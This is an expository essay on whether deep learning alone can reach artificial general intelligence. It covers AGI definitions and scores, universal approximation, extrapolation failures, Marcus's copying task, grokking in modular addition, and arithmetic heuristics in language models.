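# Why deep learning alone may fall short of artificial general intelligence: abstraction, relations, reasoning, knowledge graphs and control

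## What is claimed about deep learning and general intelligence

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) arranged in layers. A training program changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. Current chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers all use deep learning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for.

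Researchers have argued for years about whether deep learning can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sceptics hold that networks trained on data lack some feature of human thinking, such as reusable abstractions or dependable reasoning. They think other methods or components must supply it, such as symbolic search, stores of explicit facts or planning methods from control theory. Their opponents often concede the shortcomings but expect better networks to remove them. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "AGI", "cannot" and "alone".

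### Networks, transformers and language models

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function φ has to be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear φ, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

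A small example shows why layers help. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. No single unit of this kind can compute this, but two units feeding a third can: let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and output h₁ − 2h₂. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 lecture that followed their Turing Award for work on neural networks, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute the success of deep networks to this kind of composition, in which features in one layer combine in many ways to form more abstract features in the next.

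Training sets the weights of a large network, starting from random values. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Backpropagation computes, from the last layer back to the first, how L would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many small batches of examples.

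The network represents a word or an image as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Bengio and his co-authors contrast vectors with the symbols of traditional, logic-based AI, which have no internal structure and get their meaning only from their links to other symbols. Vectors can be more or less alike, so if the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close, whatever the network has learned about one carries over to the other without further training.

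The transformer, the network design behind current language models, starts with one vector for each position in the input. In every layer, each position i computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from its current vector. The layer compares the query of position i with the key of every position j and turns the matches into shares that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Practical versions also divide the matches by a constant. The new vector for position i is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. In the sentence "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the new vector for "it" can come mostly from the value for "trophy". This operation is called self-attention, and training determines which matches get the most weight.

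A language model is a network trained to predict text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is generated text in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The steps matter because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes down a partial result can use it in later passes.

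### What counts as AGI

In *The AI Race*, a critique of deep learning in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Sublime (2024) describes AGI as a hypothetical superintelligent agent that could do any intellectual task a human can, only faster and better. Sublime expects it to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember earlier problems well enough to avoid repeating its mistakes. This is a demanding definition, and it is much easier to argue that deep learning will fall short of it than of an ordinary human standard.

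*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets that lower standard and makes it measurable. It counts an AI as AGI if the AI's mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of human test results, and adapts psychological tests designed for people. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

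| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two for induction (finding the rule behind a set of cases) and one for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). The storage score is zero because neither model retains information from one conversation for use in the next.

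The total score is less trustworthy than the ten separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it retains nothing between sessions, and asks whether such a system could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede much of this. They warn that a system with no long-term storage could score 90 despite having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

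A system's score also depends on whether the test counts the model alone or the whole product. Engineers make up for poor recall by attaching a search tool, and for missing memory by feeding the model very long texts. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that hide a weakness, but someone assessing the whole product would count the search tool as part of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also finds it unclear whether performance in response to a prompt is enough, or whether the system must also act on its own initiative. On either view, the models tested in 2025 fail because the standard requires parity across the full profile.

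Other proposals set no single pass mark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, which separates depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Deep learning cannot reach AGI" can mean that it is impossible. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, holds that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". A list of failures cannot establish this, since the next network might not share them. The claim would need a proof, and one working system would refute it. It also has to be about current designs and training methods rather than networks in general, because the brain, which inspired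 neural network research, is itself a network of fairly simple units.

A weaker version of the claim is that a suitable network may exist, but training it would take more data or computing power than anyone can supply. There is suggestive evidence for this in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, which trained on the equivalent of 200 years of human play, according to a DeepMind figure cited by Sublime. Training takes this much data partly because each example carries little information. A label that picks one of N categories carries on average at most log₂N bits, so under 10 bits for a thousand categories, and a reward in a game carries only a few. Predicting text or video gives a learner far more information per example, so the argument is weaker for language models, though not refuted.

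The most common version of the claim is that deep learning is one of several components that general intelligence needs. To support this, a critic needs to show that adding a missing component fixes failures that a bigger or better-trained network does not. Defenders of deep learning reply that training may produce an equivalent of that component inside the network without anyone designing it.

### Four meanings of "alone"

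A neural network might solve 37 × 24 in any of at least four arrangements, and people have called all of them deep learning.

- A bare network goes from question to answer in one pass, with no intermediate text and no tools. It must output 888 straight away.
- A network with working text first writes that 37 × 20 is 740 and 37 × 4 is 148, reads this back, and then adds.
- A network with tools writes a line of code, and an ordinary program does the multiplication. People wrote the program, but the network determines when to call it and with what input.
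- An engineered hybrid has a fixed division of labour. Its designers send every multiplication to a calculator, whatever the network outputs.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in 2016, combines a neural network with a search procedure that people wrote. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, while the search explores possible continuations. This combination makes AlphaGo hard to use as clear evidence for either side. Sublime describes it as a combination of a neural network and tree search, but also draws a family tree in which modern game-playing systems descend from deep learning and have no symbolic ancestors. Sceptics who credit the search with the planning can cite the same victory as evidence that neural networks are not enough on their own.

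What many results show depends on how "deep learning alone" is defined. A proof that a transformer cannot do some calculation in one pass does not rule out that a network could do it by writing out intermediate steps. If a model succeeds by running code, that does not show that its weights alone are enough, although the difference may not matter to a user.

### What the critics find missing

In his 2016 talk *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, Rohrer compared what people and networks can do, regardless of how they work inside, and found four gaps. Networks could not switch context. A self-driving car trained in the United States, for example, would probably need more than a five-minute lesson to cope with British roads. Networks also could not plan. They beat people at Atari games where the current screen determined the right action, but did badly when a game required a series of actions.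 They generalized narrowly, recognizing a cat anywhere in a picture but missing similarities that did not show up in the pixels. Finally, they adapted slowly, and Rohrer wanted to see how a machine and a person would compare after ten games of chess each.

These were fair descriptions of the networks of the time, most of which were bare networks in the sense above, but some are now out of date. Rohrer complained that networks handled data poorly when it did not fit a meaningful grid, but the transformer, which appeared a year later, can operate on sets and graphs. The chess test is still just as valid, because it is about how much experience a learner needs rather than what it can eventually do.

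Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in 2018 and restated his case for general readers in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argues that deep learning lacks symbol manipulation, meaning operations over variables that work for any value, whether or not it resembles a known example. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds y to 12 and gets 14, and it would do the same for any other number. Marcus wants to keep neural networks and combine them with symbol manipulation. He notes that the vectors inside networks already look a lot like symbols, so the dispute is mainly about how a system processes them.

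Marcus's best evidence at the time was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. Marcus suspects the changing maps defeated systems that rely on similarity to past cases. He may be right, but the contest compared particular entries and did not isolate the cause. The winner was also purely symbolic, not the hybrid he recommends.

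Sublime attributes the shortfall to the basic design of neural networks. A network's input and output formats are fixed, and changing them means training again from scratch. Gradient descent needs a smooth measure of error, so it cannot accommodate hard rules or structured data. Sublime also assumes that, for a fixed network and problem, the ability to go beyond the training examples shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

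None of the three arguments seems decisive. Engineers routinely reuse trained layers for new tasks, and a network that outputs only text can still operate any program that accepts text. Transformers have solved integrals and differential equations in symbolic form, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they generally can't handle structured expressions. In the argument about diminishing returns, Sublime assumes the limit without deriving it. Even if the limit holds, a network whose examples cover nearly the whole problem has little left to generalize to, so a value near zero could still mean it has mastered the problem. The argument also gives little basis for predicting what happens when engineers enlarge the network and the data together.

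Bui argues that networks are static function approximators that cannot reorganise their own structure. The score of zero for long-term storage fits this claim quite well. But Bui's conclusion is about "genuine understanding", and the argument draws partly on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. That conclusion could still hold if a machine passed all ten groups of tests, so Bui's thesis, the boldest of the four, is also the hardest to test by measuring what machines do.

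### Closing the gaps within deep learning

Bengio and colleagues also think current deep learning has fundamental deficiencies that scaling up data and computation alone cannot overcome. They say networks need far more examples or trials than people do, and perform badly when conditions differ from those in training. They also say networks do best at quick, effortless tasks such as recognising objects, while work on tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps was still at an early stage in 2021.

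They disagree with Marcus about the remedy. They suggest groups of neurons that stand for whole objects, extra weights that change fast enough to act as short-term memory, and networks that guide a search through possible futures, as AlphaGo's do. They aim for the reasoning and manipulation of variables that symbolic AI sought, but with vectors and gradient descent. Hinton went further in 2020, when he told an interviewer that deep learning would be able to do everything. Optimists also argue that general methods have often overtaken systems with built-in knowledge as computers grew faster.

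Bengio and Marcus both co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. They can agree on what to measure, and on much of what current systems lack, without agreeing on what must be added.

The most widely quoted survey in the debate comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI convened 24 researchers under Francesca Rossi to report on 17 topics, and also polled the wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (AAAI, 2025).

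The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. The 76% may well be based on fewer than 475 answers, because participants could choose their topics. For example, only 31%, or about 150 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems. The participants answered before GPT-5 came out.

Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), and whose own alternative centres on learned world models. The survey question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs, but was limited to scaling them up. Someone who expects a new kind of network, trained by gradient descent, to reach AGI could answer "very unlikely" just as readily as someone who thinks neural networks cannot lead to AGI.

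## Approximating a function and generalizing beyond the training data

Anyone who thinks that no neural network could ever have general intelligence has to contend with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik a more general one in 1991. Take any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then some network with a single layer of m units between input and output,

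g(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘφ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

stays within ε of f everywhere in K. Cybenko's proof covers S-shaped functions φ, and Hornik's covers any φ that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Later proofs extend the result to ReLU, the φ that turns negative sums into zero.

The case of one input shows why the theorem holds. Each ReLU unit puts one bend in the output, so the output is a chain of straight segments. Suppose the target is x², and the segments join points on the curve whose x-values are h apart. Between neighbouring x-values a and b, the segment lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x), which is at most h²/4. Reducing the spacing from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lowers the maximum error from 0.0025 to 0.000025.

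### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem puts no limit on m, which can be enormous. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) constructs ReLU approximations with layers at most 8d(n + 1)ᵈ units wide, where d is the number of inputs and n controls how fine the approximation is. For n = 10, this upper bound is 1,936 units with two inputs and about two trillion with ten. Many functions need far fewer units, but the theorem does not guarantee that a network of practical size exists for a given task.

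Even if a network can represent a function, training may not find the right weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) gives an example from arithmetic. A network receives several numbers and one digit of their supposed sum, and has to judge whether that digit is right. The digits are written in an unknown code, so any symbol could stand for any value. Someone who knew the code could set suitable weights by hand, but gradient descent from a random start would have about as much trouble as it has with parity (telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), which is notoriously hard for it.

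The theorem covers only the region K. Training compares the network with f only at the training examples, and infinitely many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs there but different outputs elsewhere. Karl Weierstrass proved the same guarantee for polynomials in 1885, and a polynomial that follows a curve closely inside a region often diverges sharply from it just outside.

Gary Marcus (2018) accepts in *Deep Learning* that there might be little need for any other technique in a world with infinite data and computing power. He objects that data are finite, so a learner has to go beyond its examples.

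### Marcus's copying task

Marcus's main illustration is a very small experiment from 1997. He trained networks to copy a number, f(x) = x, with one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit. All the training examples were even. The networks usually copied even numbers they had not trained on but failed on every odd number. For example, they turned 15 into 14. Adding hidden units (units between input and output) or layers of them did not help.

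A four-digit version without hidden units shows what goes wrong. Call the digits x₃x₂x₁x₀, so that 15 is 1111. Each output has its own four weights:

yⱼ = wⱼ₃x₃ + wⱼ₂x₂ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₀x₀

If tⱼ is the correct digit, gradient descent changes the weight wⱼₖ in proportion to (tⱼ − yⱼ)xₖ. On even numbers this has three effects:

- The outputs y₃, y₂ and y₁ learn to copy, because each gets a weight of 1 on its own digit and 0 on the other two varying digits.
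- The correct value of y₀ is always 0, so its weights on x₃, x₂ and x₁ go to 0.
- The digit x₀ is always 0, so every change to a weight on x₀ is a multiple of zero. These weights stay where they started, which is usually close to 0.

When the network receives 1111, the first three outputs are 1, but y₀ equals w₀₀, which is still about 0, so the answer is 1110, or 14. Hidden layers do not solve the problem, because the weights leading out of x₀ still never change and the last output's target is still always 0.

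Suppose instead that all four outputs use the same three weights, one for the digit in the same position and one for each neighbour:

yⱼ = l·xⱼ₊₁ + c·xⱼ + r·xⱼ₋₁

Digits beyond either end count as 0. The even numbers now force c = 1 and l = r = 0, because the other positions contain plenty of 1s to copy. The last position uses the same c, so 1111 comes out as 1111.

This kind of sharing is called convolution, and image networks have used it since the 1980s. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) tried both designs on five-digit numbers. The mean squared error on odd numbers was 0.99 with separate weights and 0.00003 with shared ones. They also found that separate weights work if the digit 0 is represented by the number 1 and the digit 1 by the number 0. The last input is then always 1 during training, so its weight does change. They call this a cheap hack, but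 it shows how much the failure depends on an arbitrary choice of how to encode the digits.

The answer 14 is also consistent with the training data, because even numbers fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy every digit but make the last one 0". According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), Marcus found that people copy the odd numbers without trouble, because the identity function stands out to them. They bring an assumption to the task that is not in the data. Researchers call this an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

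Marcus's example is therefore evidence against networks with separate weights for each position, not against learning by gradient descent. He accepts that convolution solves this class of problem but objects that it is not a general solution, because it only covers patterns that stay the same when they move. Other patterns need other assumptions, such as that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. When Mitchell and colleagues reversed the order of contradictory sentences, a language network's accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. When they built the symmetry into the network's design, accuracy stayed at about 85%. In both experiments, people supplied the missing assumption. The copying task cannot show whether a network can learn such assumptions from data, which is a harder question.

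### Straight lines outside the data

A network can also copy a number as a single quantity instead of digit by digit. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports tests of networks that trained on numbers from −5 to 5 and then had to copy whole numbers from −1000 to 1000. Always answering 0 would give an average error of 500. The average error was 493 with an S-shaped φ, 84 with ReLU, and below 0.0001 with no φ.

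Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, explain why φ matters so much. Move away from the origin along any direction v, so that the input is tv for growing t. They prove that the output of a trained ReLU network approaches a straight line:

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. Any ReLU network's output must eventually become a straight line, because it has only finitely many bends. Xu and colleagues add that the deviation in slope shrinks like 1/t, and in their experiments the output was nearly straight just outside the training data. The proof assumes an idealized two-layer network with unlimited width and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments gave the same result for ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

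A network that has learned x² on the interval from −3 to 3 continues roughly along the line 6x − 9 beyond x = 3, because the curve has slope 6 there. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 about 591 instead of 10,000. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. In 14 of 15 trained networks, the output continued in nearly straight lines on both sides of the training interval.

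Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training examples and they cover every direction. If one input never varies, the guarantee no longer holds, and in their experiments the errors became much larger. Marcus's even numbers are an example, since their last binary digit never varies. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations cause similar problems. For example, if every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the collection lacks the combination of camel and grass.

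The result does not carry over directly to language models, because they output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and because many networks rescale the values passed between layers. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant default answer as the inputs became less like the training data. These networks still failed to follow the pattern, but a plausible default answer is harder to recognize as an error than an absurdly large number.

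### Does a network only interpolate?

Sceptics often sum up such failures by saying that neural networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate. The usual definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Making a prediction for a new input is interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

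The slogan is false on this definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem that if points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, and d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the convex hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is roughly 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

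They then tested real images and found that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels. The share also fell when Balestriero and colleagues replaced the pixels with the 512-number vectors that a trained image network produced for ImageNet, a standard photo collection. When they kept 10 of the numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30 numbers, only 1% did. Since image classifiers nonetheless do well on test images, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a network generalizes. This is hardly a defence of current methods, since LeCun is himself sceptical about scaling up language models.

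One objection is that an image can lie outside the hull and still be very close to it, and testing whether it lies outside doesn't measure that distance. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

The slogan about extrapolation also doesn't distinguish the numbers Marcus's network copied correctly from those it got wrong. Binary numbers are corners of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. A network that trains on 2, 4, 8 and 12 and then copies 6 and 14 is therefore extrapolating, just as it would be with 15. But 6 and 14 only recombine digits that varied during training, whereas 15 changes the last digit, which was 0 in every training example. The slogan is more defensible if it means that networks do badly when inputs vary in ways the training data did not, unless the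 network's design covers that variation.

### Rules and heuristics in arithmetic

Examining a network's internal computations gives better evidence than test scores of whether it has learned a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

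On an ordinary clock, 9 hours is a turn of 270° and 5 hours a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which leaves the hand at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network adds in much the same way:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the values for a and b through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine.
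3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Wrong answers can come close to the top score for a single k, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores well on all five. Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing frequencies from the network. Accuracy dropped to chance when they removed those five, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

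Nobody programmed the trigonometry, but grokking did depend on a penalty on large weights during training. This penalty is an inductive bias, though a much less specific one than a rule for addition. Later work found the method in other settings. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3²⁺⁴, or 3⁶, which is 1. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometry in a network that receives and produces numbers as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings led to different internal mechanisms.

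The test pairs in the 2023 experiment used the same 113 numbers as the training pairs. The network learned a separate vector for each number, so it had no way to represent a 114th. It did more than memorize, because it generalized to new pairs, but only to pairs of those 113 numbers.

Large language models seem to add quite differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of them, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any steps. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem and observed how the answer changed.

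About 200 units per layer in the middle and later layers of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 were enough to produce the answers, and most of them respond to a simple pattern. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Many small effects like this add up to favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to a recognizable pattern of this kind. They call this combination a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a general algorithm and a memorized table.

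Both results come from transformers trained by gradient descent, so a network trained this way can learn a rule but does not always do so. The results may differ because the small network had one task and a penalty that favoured compact solutions, while arithmetic is a tiny part of predicting text for a language model, but no experiment here isolates the cause. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because other researchers have found periodic features in language models too, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these as one part of the mechanism. Their finding covers models from 2024 or earlier answering in one pass, not what a model does when it writes out column addition or calls a calculator.

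### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues propose a general explanation for why systems fail outside their training data. They hold that a system generalizes to an input outside that data only if what it computes there has the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation fitted to one region, such as a chain of straight segments fitted to x², does not meet this condition, however small its error in that region. Floating-point multiplication of x by itself is also inexact, but it meets the condition for squaring because its rounding errors are unrelated to any training set.

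The criterion applies when a system is used, so the system may search for the right rule with a neural network as long as it then runs the rule itself. Rocha and colleagues add that a result is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it. They tested this on a target that depends only on a point's distance from the centre, using networks whose only input was that exact distance. The networks' error stayed below 0.05 at new angles, which the distance calculation handles exactly. At new distances, where the result depended on the fitted part, the error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

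In another experiment, the target was sin(x² + y²), and the training points lay between 1 and 2.2 from the centre. At distances up to 4, a ReLU network had an error of 2.33. Always answering 0 would have given an error of at most 1, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact function from the training data, but sine was on its list of permitted operations. When the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

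They say that their criterion "is not a theorem" and describe results that would refute it. One is a network that keeps matching a curved function exactly, no matter how far or how cleverly a tester shifts the inputs. Another is performance outside the training data that improves steadily, without levelling off, as networks and datasets grow.

The modular addition network counts against Rocha and colleagues' broader view that exact structure in today's networks comes from human designers. Its angles combine just as numbers on a clock do, and it learned them in training. They could fairly reply that the task involves only 113 numbers, so every test resembles the training data. It is also unclear how much exactness AGI needs, since people make mistakes in long multiplication and most definitions of AGI take a capable adult as the standard.

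### How much data a learner needs

Data efficiency is a separate premise from generalization, since a learner could need millions of examples and then generalize perfectly, or infer the wrong rule from three. Brenden Lake and colleagues drew attention to the comparison with people in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), and Marcus cites their work for the claim that people learn complex rules far more efficiently than deep learning does. He adds his own finding that seven-month-old infants can learn an abstract, language-like rule from two minutes of examples.

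Marcus's other example is now dated. People told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately work out whether they have one. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Today's language models can use a new word after reading a one-sentence definition in the prompt, although they usually lose the definition when the conversation ends, and they acquire this ability by training on far more text than anyone could read. The apparent size of this gap between models and people depends on what counts as data. LeCun, for instance, includes everything a child sees.

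Rocha and colleagues offer an explanation for why neural networks need so much data. They fitted x² with networks of a fixed size and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the networks used rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing the bends better. With more input variables, the bends have to be placed in a much larger space. To reach an error of ε with d input variables, a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) straight pieces, unless the target function has structure the network can exploit.

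They also report that programs that learn logical rules often succeed with tens or hundreds of examples where a comparable network needs orders of magnitude more. They don't quantify this advantage because the available mathematical bounds for the two kinds of learner measure different things. The symbolic programs also have to search through a number of possible rules that grows very rapidly with rule length, and the bounds in their favour assume that the right rule is among the candidates.

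The copying task has the same trade-off. If the design is yⱼ = c·xⱼ, a single example containing a 1 is enough to learn to copy every number, odd or even. But this design could never learn to reverse the digits, however many examples it had, whereas the network with separate weights could.

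## What abstraction is and how a system can learn it

The copying network with shared weights got odd numbers right because its designers built in the assumption that every digit works the same way. That assumption is an abstraction, which keeps what several cases have in common and drops the rest, so a system can reuse it on new cases. Critics of deep learning doubt that training alone produces abstractions like this.

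### Compression, categories and analogies

Compression shortens a description, and abstraction often does too, because one rule can replace many cases. But a short description may be useless for anything except the data it came from. A zip file of a novel is much smaller than the novel but doesn't help anyone write another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a drawing of a skull. The shortest description of the drawing might have no separate part for the jaw, so nobody could use it to draw the same skull with its mouth open.

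Categorization puts an item in a class. Melanie Mitchell points out in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a vision system can label a photo of the Golden Gate as a bridge and still lack most of what people know about bridges. People understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a nose and what it means to bridge the gender gap. They can also work out what would happen to someone who drove across a raised drawbridge.

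An analogy maps one situation onto another, and Mitchell argues that this is how people extend a concept such as "bridge" to new cases. According to a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, people drawing an analogy mainly match relations, not properties. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they match the way one thing revolves around another rather than properties such as colour.

Douglas Hofstadter's letter puzzles show abstraction on a small scale. If abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? A natural answer is ppqqrrtt, where each pair of letters plays the role of a single letter. The abstraction is "replace the last item with its successor", where an item can be a letter or a group.

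*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) draws these boundaries differently. It counts recognition and categorization as forms of analogy-making because all three depend on perceiving similarity.

### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

The second edition of François Chollet's textbook distinguishes two kinds of analogy. In value-centric analogy, things are alike because they lie close together on continuous scales, as two photos of cats do in shape and texture. In program-centric analogy, things are alike because the same program handles both. Sorting names alphabetically and sorting parcels by weight are alike in this way, although names and parcels have nothing else in common.

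A system that relies on the wrong kind of similarity makes characteristic mistakes. In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes an image network that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. He also recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The question closely resembles a well-known trick question in which both weights are one kilo.

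He argues that such mistakes are inherent in deep learning:

1. A trained network is a chain of continuous transformations from one space of vectors to another.
2. Such transformations suit perception but not step-by-step logic, such as carrying a digit in addition.
3. Training therefore produces a network that interpolates between its examples instead of carrying out the algorithm.
4. More layers and more data do not change this, so a system also needs a way to put together new programs when it meets a new problem.

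Addition shows why the second step is plausible. The sum 4998 + 1 is 4999, but 4999 + 1 is 5000, so raising one input by 1 changes every digit of the answer. A method that relies on similar inputs having similar outputs will do badly here.

The first premise is correct, at least up to the point where a language model picks a token. But a continuous function can still carry digits perfectly. Let s be the sum of two digits and any carry from the column to the right, which makes it a whole number from 0 to 19. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the new carry:

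carry = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

This gives 0 for s = 9, 1 for s = 10, and 6 − 5 = 1 for s = 15. The digit to write down is s − 10 × carry. The function rises continuously from 0 to 1 between s = 9 and s = 10, but a sum of whole digits is never between those values. Carrying through a long number this way takes one step per digit, so a bare network with few layers would need another method.

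Chollet has better evidence on whether training finds such a solution. He reports that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never perfect. He puts the accuracy of leading language models at about 70% when they do not run code, but does not name the models. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models also fits his account. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined does not, because the rule it learned relies on rotations, which are continuous transformations. The third premise therefore describes only a tendency of training.

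Chollet's claim that bigger models had made no progress in adapting to new problems now looks weaker, because scores on his own ARC puzzles have risen steeply. However, scale is not the only thing that has changed.

### Features that become more general

Defenders of deep learning reply that networks already learn abstractions, layer by layer. In an image network, for instance, units in an early layer might respond to a vertical edge, each at a different spot. If e₁ to eₙ are their responses, a unit in the next layer can output the largest:

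max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Its output stays the same if the edge moves from one of these spots to another. The output shows that an edge is present but not its exact position, which makes it an abstraction in the sense above. Further layers can combine edges into an eye and eyes into a face, tolerating more variation in position and lighting at each stage. Designers chose the "largest response" operation, but training determines which features go into it.

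The success of language models makes this reply more convincing, because a single trained network now handles many different tasks. Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that good internal representations will develop by themselves as data and computing power grow. They say researchers rarely state this belief outright, and they question the main argument for it, which is that good performance suggests good representations.

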